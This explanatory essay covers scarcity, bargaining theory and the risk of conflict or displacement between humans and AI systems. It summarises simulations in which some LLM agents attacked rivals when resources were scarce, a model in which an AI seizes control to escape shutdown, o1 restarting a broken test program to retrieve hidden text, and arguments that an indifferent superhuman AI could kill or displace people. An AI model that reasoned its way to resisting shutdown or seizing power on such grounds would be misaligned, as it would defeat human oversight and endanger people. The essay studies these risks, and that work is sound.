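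These studies make it reasonable to believe that rapid growth raises the risk of war in poor countries that depend on farming, but a higher risk does not make war inevitable. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 2% chance of civil war breaking out each year, and population pressure doubles this to 4%. Its chance of avoiding war for ten years falls from 82% to 66%, and for 50 years from 36% to 13%, so war becomes very likely if the pressure lasts. In most countries it has not lasted, because families became smaller. Governments have also found other ways to feed a growing population, such as trade and better crops. Even when resources are scarce, war starts only if someone expects fighting to work out better than a deal.

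We can also learn almost nothing about extinction from the wars in these studies. The Second World War, the deadliest in history, killed about 3% of the world's population, and there were more people in 1950 than in 1940. But both sides in every war so far have been human, so even a total victory left people alive. Wars also have neutral countries, and winners usually want someone to work or pay taxes. A war against a nonhuman rival might have none of these limits. The historical record is evidence about whether shortages lead people to fight, but not about what would happen if people lost to such a rival.

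### AI agents in a world without food

Researchers have no such war to study, but they can put language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, into simulated worlds where the models compete for resources. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed models as agents on a 30-by-30 grid. At each step, a program described an agent's surroundings in words and the agent replied with an action. Moving used two units of energy and staying put used one, while a square with food supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The instructions listed what each agent could do but didn't tell it to survive.

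When food was plentiful, the agents multiplied. In one experiment, agents running on GPT-4o-mini could spend 150 units to make a new agent, but could not share or attack. Their population grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths. In another, agents could share and attack, and the population was capped at 60. GPT-4o agents shared a lot and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared.

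The scarcity test was much harsher. Two agents started next to each other with 20 units each, and there was no food. The researchers then repeated the test with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the instructions.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
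| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So the same shortage led some models to attack and others to give energy away. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests that each model was tested only six times with each set of instructions. If so, the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100% where a model attacked in five of six trials, and as high as 46% where it attacked in none.

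The effect of the extra sentence is hard to interpret. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a game because its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But the first set of instructions also described an invented world, so GPT-4o may simply have continued two different kinds of story as its training text made likely. People have written a great deal about desperate survivors, and the list of actions included "attack and kill".

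Nothing happens to a language model when its character runs out of energy. *The Energy Society* (2026), a similar simulation in which agents use up a budget by producing text, explicitly calls survival only an analogy. Role-play therefore can't show whether AI systems want to survive, or how often one would attack in a real shortage. It can show that a model may choose to attack without being told to, and that a small change in wording can prevent the attack. Wording is a limited safeguard, though, because nobody controls every sentence that a working AI system reads. A model that controlled real equipment could do as much harm by acting out a story as by following an instinct.

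### AI agents sharing a lake

Other simulations test whether agents can avoid creating a shortage. The best known is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to study how language models manage shared resources (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024). In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double at the end of each month, up to that limit, so the agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month indefinitely.

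The agents have little room for error. If each takes 10 tons, the lake is full again every month. If each takes 11, the stock falls to 90 tons, then 70, then 30, and in the fourth month there are not enough fish left for everyone's catch. In 2024 most models destroyed their resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 53% of runs, but only 33% when a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined the group. The agents overused the resource less when they could discuss it.

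Newer models are better at this, at least when the agents have equal power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a similar shared fund. Five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-5, preserved it in every run. When one agent was made a "king", who chose last and could take everything the others had left, GPT-5 failed in every run, after about four of the 12 rounds on average. Only GPT-4o still succeeded every time. Each model had just five runs, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The version with the king is more relevant to the relationship between people and a more powerful population.

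Greater ability does not reliably make AI models cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews experiments in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated no better, and some capable models failed to cooperate even when it required no sacrifice. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of models and instructions, but it used a repeated two-player game, in which each player can respond directly to a betrayal. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups containing two different models faced a shared risk, and the results varied greatly depending on which two models were combined.

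These agents could all have lived well if they had restrained themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) also tested a lake that could not support everyone. Each of five agents needed seven units of fish per round, or 35 in total. The lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28, enough for four. The agents, which ran on eight models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, could write laws and vote on them. A law could limit catches, move savings from one agent to another or expel a member.

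When the lake was healthy, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 for groups that could not. This difference could be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the shrinking lake, they managed it once in 40 runs. In three quarters of the runs, no agent lasted to the end, although there could have been enough fish for four. The agents could not attack each other. A shortage of a fifth was usually enough to ruin everyone because they kept fishing.

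The agents were also reluctant to expel one another. They often proposed expelling a member, but when the preview of a law named the victim, only 1.6% of these proposals passed. Their reluctance depended heavily on how the choice was presented. In a separate test, voters approved the same law 8% of the time when the preview named someone, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no victim. A one-sentence note could raise how often agents accepted their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

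Rehm also gave 40 groups in the shrinking lake a shared reserve of 100 units, which could cover the entire shortage by feeding the fifth agent for the whole game. Proposals to expel anyone almost disappeared, and ten groups kept all five members alive. Another group avoided starvation after removing a member. In the other 29, agents still starved or the lake collapsed.

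## Would it be rational to fight a rival that grows faster?

Scarcity can raise the risk of war, but it can't explain war by itself, because fighting destroys part of what is already scarce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would ever fight when they could agree on a settlement beforehand and avoid that destruction.

### Why a deal usually beats war

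In Fearon's example, two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player on average. Any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting.

More generally, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be what war costs A and B as shares of the prize. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share, *x*, satisfies

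*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂

The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the harm war would do to both sides combined, so it never disappears while war is harmful. A stronger side can demand a larger share, but it doesn't have to fight to get it. A conflict of interest, however severe, can therefore explain war only if something also prevents a deal.

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. If both players feel certain of victory, each thinks war is worth $80, so no split of $100 satisfies both. Talking may not correct the mistake, because each side can gain by exaggerating its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders underestimated Japan's forces. According to Fearon, Japan could not have corrected them just by telling them how strong it was. They would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have spoiled the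 plan.

Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the two sides could still draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But whoever loses the draw may fight anyway. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Growth can create the same problem even when the prize is easy to divide.

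### A rival that is still growing

In a hypothetical example, humans and an AI population share one unit of resources this year and another next year. Each side would lose 0.1 units in a war in either year, and the winner would take everything that remains. Humans would win with probability 0.8 this year but 0.2 next year.

If humans fight this year, they can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 units.

If humans keep the peace, they can get at most all of this year's unit. Next year the AI population could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 units from a war, so it would not accept less, and humans could get at most 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 units to humans, and they do better by fighting now.

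Yet both sides would prefer a deal to war. If humans received all of this year's unit and 0.6 of next year's, they would have 1.6 units and the AI population would have 0.4, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 if they fought this year. But next year, the AI population could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.4. It might sincerely promise now to accept 0.4, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Fearon notes that a declining side in this position attacks because it expects to dislike the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects a later invasion.

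A smaller shift in power can leave room for peace. If humans would still have an even chance of winning next year, the AI population could get only 0.4 by fighting then. Humans could therefore get up to 0.6 next year and 1.6 in total, which is more than they would get by fighting this year. But avoiding next year's war saves 0.2 units, and humans are better off keeping the peace than fighting this year only if they get more than half of that saving.

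Growth in resources can make war more attractive to humans, even though there is more to share. Let next year's resources be *g* units instead of one, with everything else as in the first case. War this year is then worth 0.8(1 + *g*) − 0.1 to humans, and peace is worth at most 1.1 + 0.2*g*, so war is better once *g* exceeds about 0.67.

| Humans' chance of winning next year | Resources next year (*g*) | Value of war this year | Most that peace can be worth |
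|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Growing resources make war more tempting here, because whoever wins this year also gets next year's larger supply. If next year's resources are triple this year's, war becomes the better choice even when humans' chance of winning would stay at 50%.

These calculations assume that every unit of resources is equally valuable and that defeat is no worse than getting no resources. If defeat means extinction, going to war this year carries a 20% chance of extinction, while a peaceful settlement leaves humans alive with a smaller share. People who need 0.3 units a year to live well, and care little about having more, could get enough through peace, so fighting would be reckless. Even a small share may be plenty for them if the total is large. An early war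 can therefore be rational for a side that wants as many resources as possible, but it would be foolish for a side that mainly wants to survive.

Peace is this safe only if the balance of power stops shifting. If humans' chance of winning keeps falling, the share they can defend falls too.

### How fast is too fast?

Powell found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than fighting would waste, so both the size and the speed of the shift matter.

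Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and that humans start out four times as strong as the AI population. If AI strength doubles every year while human strength stays the same, humans' chance of winning falls from 80% in the first year to 67%, 50%, 33% and then 20% in the fifth. The table assumes one unit of resources a year for five years, and war again costs each side 0.1 units. The last column instead gives the cost of war above which peace could be better for humans.

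| Doubling time of AI strength | Value of war in the first year | Most that peace can be worth | Cost of war above which peace can be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.25 |
| 2 years | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.02 |

The AI population's threat is greatest in the year when fighting would gain it the most. If its strength doubles yearly, this is the third year, when it has an even chance of winning three units and can expect 1.4 units after losses from the war. That leaves 3.6 units for humans. If its strength doubles every three months, the threat peaks in the second year, when it can expect 3.1 units.

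Slower growth makes peace easier, but only if the two sides don't look far ahead. If both look 20 years ahead and AI strength doubles every two years, war in the first year is worth 15.9 units to humans, while peace is worth at most about 10.5. For people who care about the distant future, slowing a rival's growth may not be enough to secure peace. The rival's power has to level off at some point, or war has to become much more destructive.

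In Powell's version of the model, war permanently destroys a share *d* of all resources, and the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by Δ. If that side is patient enough, it prefers to attack whenever Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. If its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.2, such a side prefers to attack unless war would destroy at least 37.5% of all resources.

Leaders do seem to think this way, but it hasn't always led to war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war but probably didn't cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, the United States might have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment.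 The United States never started such a war, although the Soviet Union went on to build an enormous nuclear arsenal. This case is encouraging but imperfect, because nuclear weapons made war more destructive as well as making the rival more powerful.

The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In his view, explaining why a particular war happened is much like explaining why a coin came up heads. If he is right, a growing rival can make war more likely without making it inevitable.

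### Humans and AI systems

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He thinks war between them and humanity would be unusually likely for three reasons.

The first obstacle to a peaceful bargain is poor information. Multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, and neither side would have an earlier war to learn from. Researchers also have little insight into how AI systems reach their goals. Humans may be overconfident, perhaps because they can't imagine bargaining with an AI system. Because either side could bluff, a claim of strength needs proof, but giving proof can weaken the side that makes the claim. Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. If an AI system proved that it could shut down a power grid, people would learn which weakness to repair.

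But uncertainty causes war only when the sides are too optimistic about their own chances. If both expect to lose, they will both accept a wider range of deals. Goldstein's case therefore depends on humans or AI systems being overconfident, and he gives better reasons to expect this of humans.

The second reason is that power may shift quickly. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may increasingly help to improve themselves. A bargain could also shift power, since letting AI systems improve themselves would strengthen them and accepting an off-switch would weaken them. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power.

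That may be too pessimistic. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which one state repeatedly demands territory from another, and each gain makes it stronger. The states never fight if a small gain changes the odds of winning only slightly. But if a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the state that gives way loses all its territory bit by bit, because no single loss is worth a war. Gradual concessions to a growing AI population could likewise lead to humanity's displacement without a war.

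The third reason concerns how a war would be fought. Enemies often limit a war by respecting obvious lines, such as a border or the line between nuclear and other weapons. Political scientists call these focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So holding back makes sense only for a side that thinks its enemy will probably do the same.

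Humans and AI systems might lack suitable lines for limiting a war, because AI systems may have no civilians or cities to spare in return for ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. This matters for extinction because a limited war leaves survivors by design. However, Fearon doubted that a few states would have much trouble with games of this kind if they could communicate, and humans and AI systems could presumably talk to each other.

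Goldstein suggests a remedy for each problem:

- Developers could measure dangerous abilities better, run war games and build AI systems that analyse information more as people do.
- Governments could limit how fast AI capabilities grow and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems.
- Humans could give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish lists that match each human city with a cluster of computers.

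He also proposes more trade and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions, because democracies almost never fight each other.

The two-year example most directly supports the limit on growth, because peace became possible there when humans' later chance of winning was 0.5 instead of 0.2. The limit would also benefit the AI population, which would get at least 0.4 units in peace, compared with 0.3 from a war this year. Fearon similarly argued that a rising state can have good reason to limit its own strength if this prevents an attack. Verification is the hard part, because any company or country that secretly broke the limit would gain an advantage. A separate AI territory could make matters worse if it held the power stations and chip factories that AI systems need to grow.

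Goldstein does not apply his argument to AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humans. A weaker side can hope to keep at most a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning a war plus the stronger side's losses from fighting. If humans had a 1% chance of winning and their rival's losses would equal 1% of the prize, humans could keep at most 2%. As the gap in power widens, both numbers approach zero, so an overwhelmingly stronger AI might have as little reason to bargain with humans as people have to bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill.

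### Property and contracts for AI systems

Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They think existing law makes this worse. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. People and AI systems could then make many small, mutually beneficial exchanges, which would give each side something to lose by attacking.

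In the two-year example, losing trade would make war worse for both sides. Suppose that peaceful trade next year would be worth *s* units to each side, and that war would end it. The AI population would accept a smaller share of the disputed unit to keep trading, so the maximum value of peace to humans would rise from 1.3 to 1.3 + 2*s*. Peace could then be better than war for humans if trade were worth more than 0.1 units to each side.

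Salib and Goldstein think that only some rights would help prevent conflict, and that a right not to suffer needless harm, like those some animals have, would do little. In a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, they argue that humans could not credibly promise to honour rights that protect only an AI system's wellbeing, especially as AI systems improved.

Courts can protect a corporation's property, and protect other people from the corporation, because the state is stronger than either. If AI systems became stronger than the state, people's property would be safe only while AI systems gained more from trade than from theft. Trade is a better safeguard than a promise to respect property, but it lasts only as long as people have something to sell that AI systems cannot get more cheaply another way.

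Repeated exchange also provides less protection when one attack can end the relationship for good. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter such an attack, because the victim would be dead. A thousand honest small trades are therefore weak evidence about what an AI system would do if it could win permanently.

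Property could also make AI systems more powerful, since they could use it to buy chips and electricity or hire people. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same rights, and cites estimates that AI workers could speed up progress on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution. In the two-year example, if faster growth made next year's resources three units instead of one, trade would have to be worth more than 0.7 units to each side, instead of 0.1, before peace could be better than war. Governments could tax or limit AI property, but this would also reduce what AI systems could lose by fighting.

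These objections suggest that rights would work best while the two sides were fairly equal and needed each other, and that rights alone would not maintain those conditions. They do not show that rights would fail.

### A proof that peace is impossible?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a stronger conclusion from a simpler model. An AI system receives a reward of 1 in every period that it keeps running. In each period there is a fixed probability, *p*, that humans will shut it down. It can instead pay a one-off cost to seize control, which always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown. The AI system counts a reward one period later as worth only a fraction, *γ*, of the same reward now. Seizing control pays if the cost is below

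*C\** = *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

For a patient AI system with *γ* = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, *C\** is about 49, so the system would give up about 49 periods' worth of reward to escape that risk.

Growth has the same effect as patience, because an AI system that expects to grow has more to lose by being shut down. With *γ* = 0.95 and the same risk of shutdown, the system would give up at most about 2 periods' worth of reward to seize control. If its reward grew by 4% per period, it would give up as much as about 37 times its starting reward.

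Saklakov then considers humans who understand the AI system's incentives. He argues that if the system would lose nothing by seizing control, no stable peace exists, and either it attacks or humans shut it down first. If it would be worse off after seizing control, both sides can safely leave each other alone. He concludes that developers need to give AI systems values under which harming people would leave the systems much worse off.

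The result is less general than it sounds. In this model, "conflict" includes humans switching the AI system off, which doesn't threaten human survival. The result also depends on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the patient system in the example would need a better than 51% chance of success to justify trying, even if the attempt had no other downside.

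Humans can also change the probability of shutdown. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% per period lowers *C\** from 49 to 8, though it leaves people less able to stop an AI system that turns out to be dangerous. The model also leaves out bargaining, so the AI system cannot accept limits in return for a guarantee that it may keep running. Fearon showed that deals of this sort exist whenever war would cause losses. Saklakov's argument therefore shows that trust alone fails when an AI system would gain by betraying it, but not that every deal must fail. A deal would still have to solve the commitment problem.

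### Neither side is a single party

The analysis so far assumes that humanity and AI each act as a single party with a single goal. Real wars begin with decisions by particular leaders, who may gain from a war while others suffer the harm.

Powell gives a model of how this can prevent a deal. For example, a government might control 80% of its country's resources while in office and 20% if it lost power. In peacetime it has a 50% chance of staying in office, so it expects to control half of the country's resources. A victory would raise that chance to 90% and its expected share to 74%. The country has a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the disputed resource. The country as a whole should accept any deal that gives it more than 63% of the resource. But the government would need a deal that gives the country 93% to match what it expects from war, and the rival would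 concede at most 73%. The government therefore chooses war, although the country would be better off with a deal.

AI systems may not act as a single group either. Goldstein thinks they could fight without a government of their own, like rebels in a civil war, but they would still have to coordinate. He suggests building AI systems with different designs, which might make coordination harder, and giving them ties to existing countries. If AI systems fought alongside the countries or companies that owned them, the winning side would include humans, as in every war so far.

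Having more parties also makes agreements harder to keep. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI system with something to gain from seizing power could draw all the others into a conflict. Human groups have competing interests too. A company that profits from a growing AI population has reason to oppose a limit on its growth, and a government that fears a foreign rival may want its own AI systems to grow even faster. Humanity might therefore do nothing about a growing rival, even if fighting it or agreeing to limit it would be better for people as a whole.

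## Could humans be wiped out without a war?

*Paramecium caudatum* disappeared from Gause's tubes without a fight, because its rival took more and more of the food. People could lose what they live on in a similar way. An expanding industry might take the land, sunlight and mild climate they need, or they might become too poor to buy food. They might also lose the political power to prevent either outcome.

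Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. They present these as possibilities that people can work to avoid, not as inevitable. Whether people could avoid displacement depends on what protects them, which differs from route to route.

### An industry that takes over the planet

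Solar panels that covered the ground completely and converted a fifth of the sunlight would produce about 40 watts per square metre in places where sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over the year. At that rate, panels covering an area equal to the world's cropland, about 16 million square kilometres, would supply about 640,000 gigawatts, more than 180 times the electricity that the world generates now. An industry that started by using as much electricity as the world generates today and doubled its use every year would need all of the panels' output within eight years. Covering another third of the world's land with panels would meet its demand for only two more years.

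The industry could use nuclear power instead, but waste heat would then become the problem. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, that heat alone could make large areas too hot for humans in about ten years.

These figures show what could happen if nobody limited the industry. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could limit one run by a superhuman AI. Besides their 2025 book, they have defended this view in shorter pieces. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, and Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, reason roughly as follows:

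1. Developers train AI systems to solve harder and harder problems, and this training rewards persistence.
2. A very capable system ends up with goals that nobody intended, and it can serve at least one of them a little better by using more energy.
3. The system therefore keeps expanding. It doesn't have to choose between the asteroids and the Earth, because it can use both.
4. The expansion destroys what people need to live. If the system builds a shell around the Sun, for example, the Earth freezes.
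5. The system does nothing to prevent this, because it doesn't care about people. They can't stop it, and they have nothing to sell that it couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere.

The last step assumes that the AI is indifferent to people and far stronger than they are. Soares acknowledges the first assumption and argues for it elsewhere. His post explains only why a truly indifferent AI would kill us. The second matters just as much, because an AI of roughly human power would have to bargain with people or risk a war. Neither assumption follows from growth. An AI that grew equally fast but valued human life could build its power stations in space and leave the Earth alone.

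Yudkowsky's evidence for persistence includes a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the test's set-up, started a new copy of the program and had the copy print the text. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence. It is weaker evidence for the second step, because a system can work hard at a limited task without having a goal that more energy would always help it achieve.

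Yudkowsky replies that a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to serve it, since that could be the easiest way to get what it wants. He adds that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. His argument therefore requires only one AI system that expands without limit and that no other system or government stops.

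Soares also thinks the AI would have a reason to get rid of people, because a species that has built one superhuman AI might build a rival. Killing people for this reason would be closer to a pre-emptive attack than to displacement. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replied that a system this powerful would have the resources to assign several AI guards to every person.

The energy in living things is a less convincing motive. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times as much energy as that square metre receives from the Sun in a day. That is plausible for land, but the biosphere can be burned only once, and all living things together hold about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a few days.

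### When wages no longer buy food

People could also go hungry while everyone respected the law. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider machines that can do everything human workers do. Output, *Y*, then depends on capital, *K* (no longer the carrying capacity), and on the sum of human labour, *H*, and machine labour, *M*:

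*Y = F(K, H + M)*

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output. If *M* rises while *K* stays the same, each worker has less equipment to use, so wages fall. Korinek and Stiglitz show that, in the short run, the owners of capital gain exactly as much as existing workers lose.

But machines can also build more equipment. In this version of the model, if capital grows as fast as labour, wages return to their earlier level, even when machine labour grows exponentially. People then earn a tiny share of the world's income but can buy as much as before.

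Land changes the result because nobody can make more of it. As machine labour multiplies, businesses compete for land and drive up its price. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that such scarce resources eventually limit growth, real wages fall, and the owners of those resources take all the gains.

For example, if landowners always receive 20% of all income, equipment grows in proportion to labour, and technology stays the same, then multiplying labour by *n* multiplies wages by *n*^-0.2 and rents by *n*^0.8.

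| Total labour, compared with human labour alone | Wage in goods | Rent per hectare | Land that a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 63% | 6.3 | 10% |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 251 | 0.1% |

If AI labour began equal to human labour and doubled every year, it would reach the bottom row in about ten years. Better technology could offset the fall in wages, and even in the bottom row a fourfold rise in productivity would be enough. But rents would also quadruple, so a day's work would still rent only a thousandth as much land as before. The effect on food would be somewhere in between, because farmers can replace some of their land with greenhouses and machinery, but not all of it.

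The law of comparative advantage, an old result in economics, seems to offer some protection. Under this law, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour, and Sylvania, which is slower at making both, needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 buns, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

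The law of comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but it doesn't guarantee that either side will earn enough to live on. Suppose a person's work is worth $20 a day to a company run by AI, and the land needed to grow a day's food rents for $5. The person can afford to eat. If power companies bid the rent up to $30, the person can't, even though the AI-run company would still gain from hiring them at any wage below $20.

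It might not even hire them. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that if a worker's labour is worth less than their cost of living, an employer cannot simply offer a lower wage, because the worker would be too hungry to do the job.

Something like this happened to working horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out in 2007 that England had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million in 1960. Clark observed that there was always a wage at which these horses could have kept their jobs, but it became too low to pay for their feed.

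The number of American horses fell by an average of nearly 5% a year, slowly enough that owners could have achieved much of the decline by breeding fewer foals. A human population could shrink in the same way if most people were too poor to have children. But horses, unlike people, couldn't own the tractors that replaced them or the land they ploughed. Their numbers also recovered somewhat once people wanted them for other reasons, and the United States now has more than six million, mostly for recreation, racing and showing. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses survived the loss of their economic value because some people like having them around.

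Owning property could save people whose work had become worthless. In the last row of the table, someone who lives on wages can buy a quarter as much as before, while someone who owns a hectare receives 251 times as much rent. Under the same growth, the wage earner may starve while the landowner becomes rich. Most people are closer to the wage earner's position. The World Inequality Report estimated in 2022 that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2% of all wealth.

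Governments could share the gains by taxing them. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxes on land and similar resources, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. If wages made up half of all income at the start of the example, a tax of less than 1% on rents in the last row would replace all the goods that human workers had lost. Land itself would be much harder to buy back, because people who wanted to use half the world's land would need half of all the rent, however rich the economy had become.

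### Losing the power to object

A tax on land helps people only if a government collects it and spends the money on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that institutions could gradually stop serving people even if no AI system tried to seize power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

One argument starts from the fact that institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need members who survive to pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect people without losing much. A state that gets its money from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and voters without incomes find it harder to put pressure on the state. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, which could persuade people to hand over still more decisions to AI.

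Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction, because people might no longer be able to secure the substantial resources they need. They also think it could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended, since an obedient system can help a company or a state profit at everyone else's expense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long after such a process.

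Countries that live on oil revenue offer some evidence about governments that don't depend on their people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Even if Ross was right, people who lose political influence don't necessarily starve. Kuwait and Qatar support their citizens generously with oil money. But their rulers are human and live among people who could rebel, and a state with automated police would have less reason to fear a rebellion.

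In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, criticizes the economic part of the argument. He points out that if AI systems can't own property, their owners receive all the income from their work. Even if AI systems earned wages, Malthus's logic might apply to them first. Companies could quickly build more chips and run more copies, so competition could push AI wages down to the cost of electricity and hardware. People would then receive more from their investments than AI systems did from their work, and governments could tax AI wages at more than 50%.

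Davidson expects a small group of owners and officials to gain power, rather than all humans to lose it. He sees no good reason why a few dozen leaders of the main AI companies and governments, with truthful AI advisers, would compete until they had lost control themselves. He thinks this outcome is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

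This is a good objection to the claim that gradual disempowerment would lead to extinction. But nearly everyone outside the small group could still die, because humanity would not be extinct if only a few million owners survived.

Defenders of the argument reply that formal ownership may not give people real control. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what it collects. Owners also depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and they are more vulnerable when property is all they have, because people whose labour is worthless can't earn back what they lose. But British kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Parliament fought a civil war against one and had him executed, and another fled the country. The monarchy then survived for centuries with little power and great wealth, so the example doesn't suggest that those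 who lose control must die out.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for considering only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also act on what they expect. If customers expect a sound bank to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank may collapse. If people expect AI to leave them powerless, they may likewise organize against it long before it can do so. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than by the AI itself. If he is right, a quiet decline is less likely, partly because serious social conflict is more likely.

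Davidson also expects people to understand the problem better as it develops, and to have AI systems that can help them respond. Responding requires institutions that still notice and correct their mistakes. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough to do this, and whether an already poorly informed society would recognize the danger. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where voters' influence comes from, voters have less to bargain with each year they wait.

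### Is it cheap to spare people?

If AI systems became stronger than every government, people's property rights and votes would count only as long as the AI systems respected them. Human survival would depend on whether the systems cared about people at least a little.

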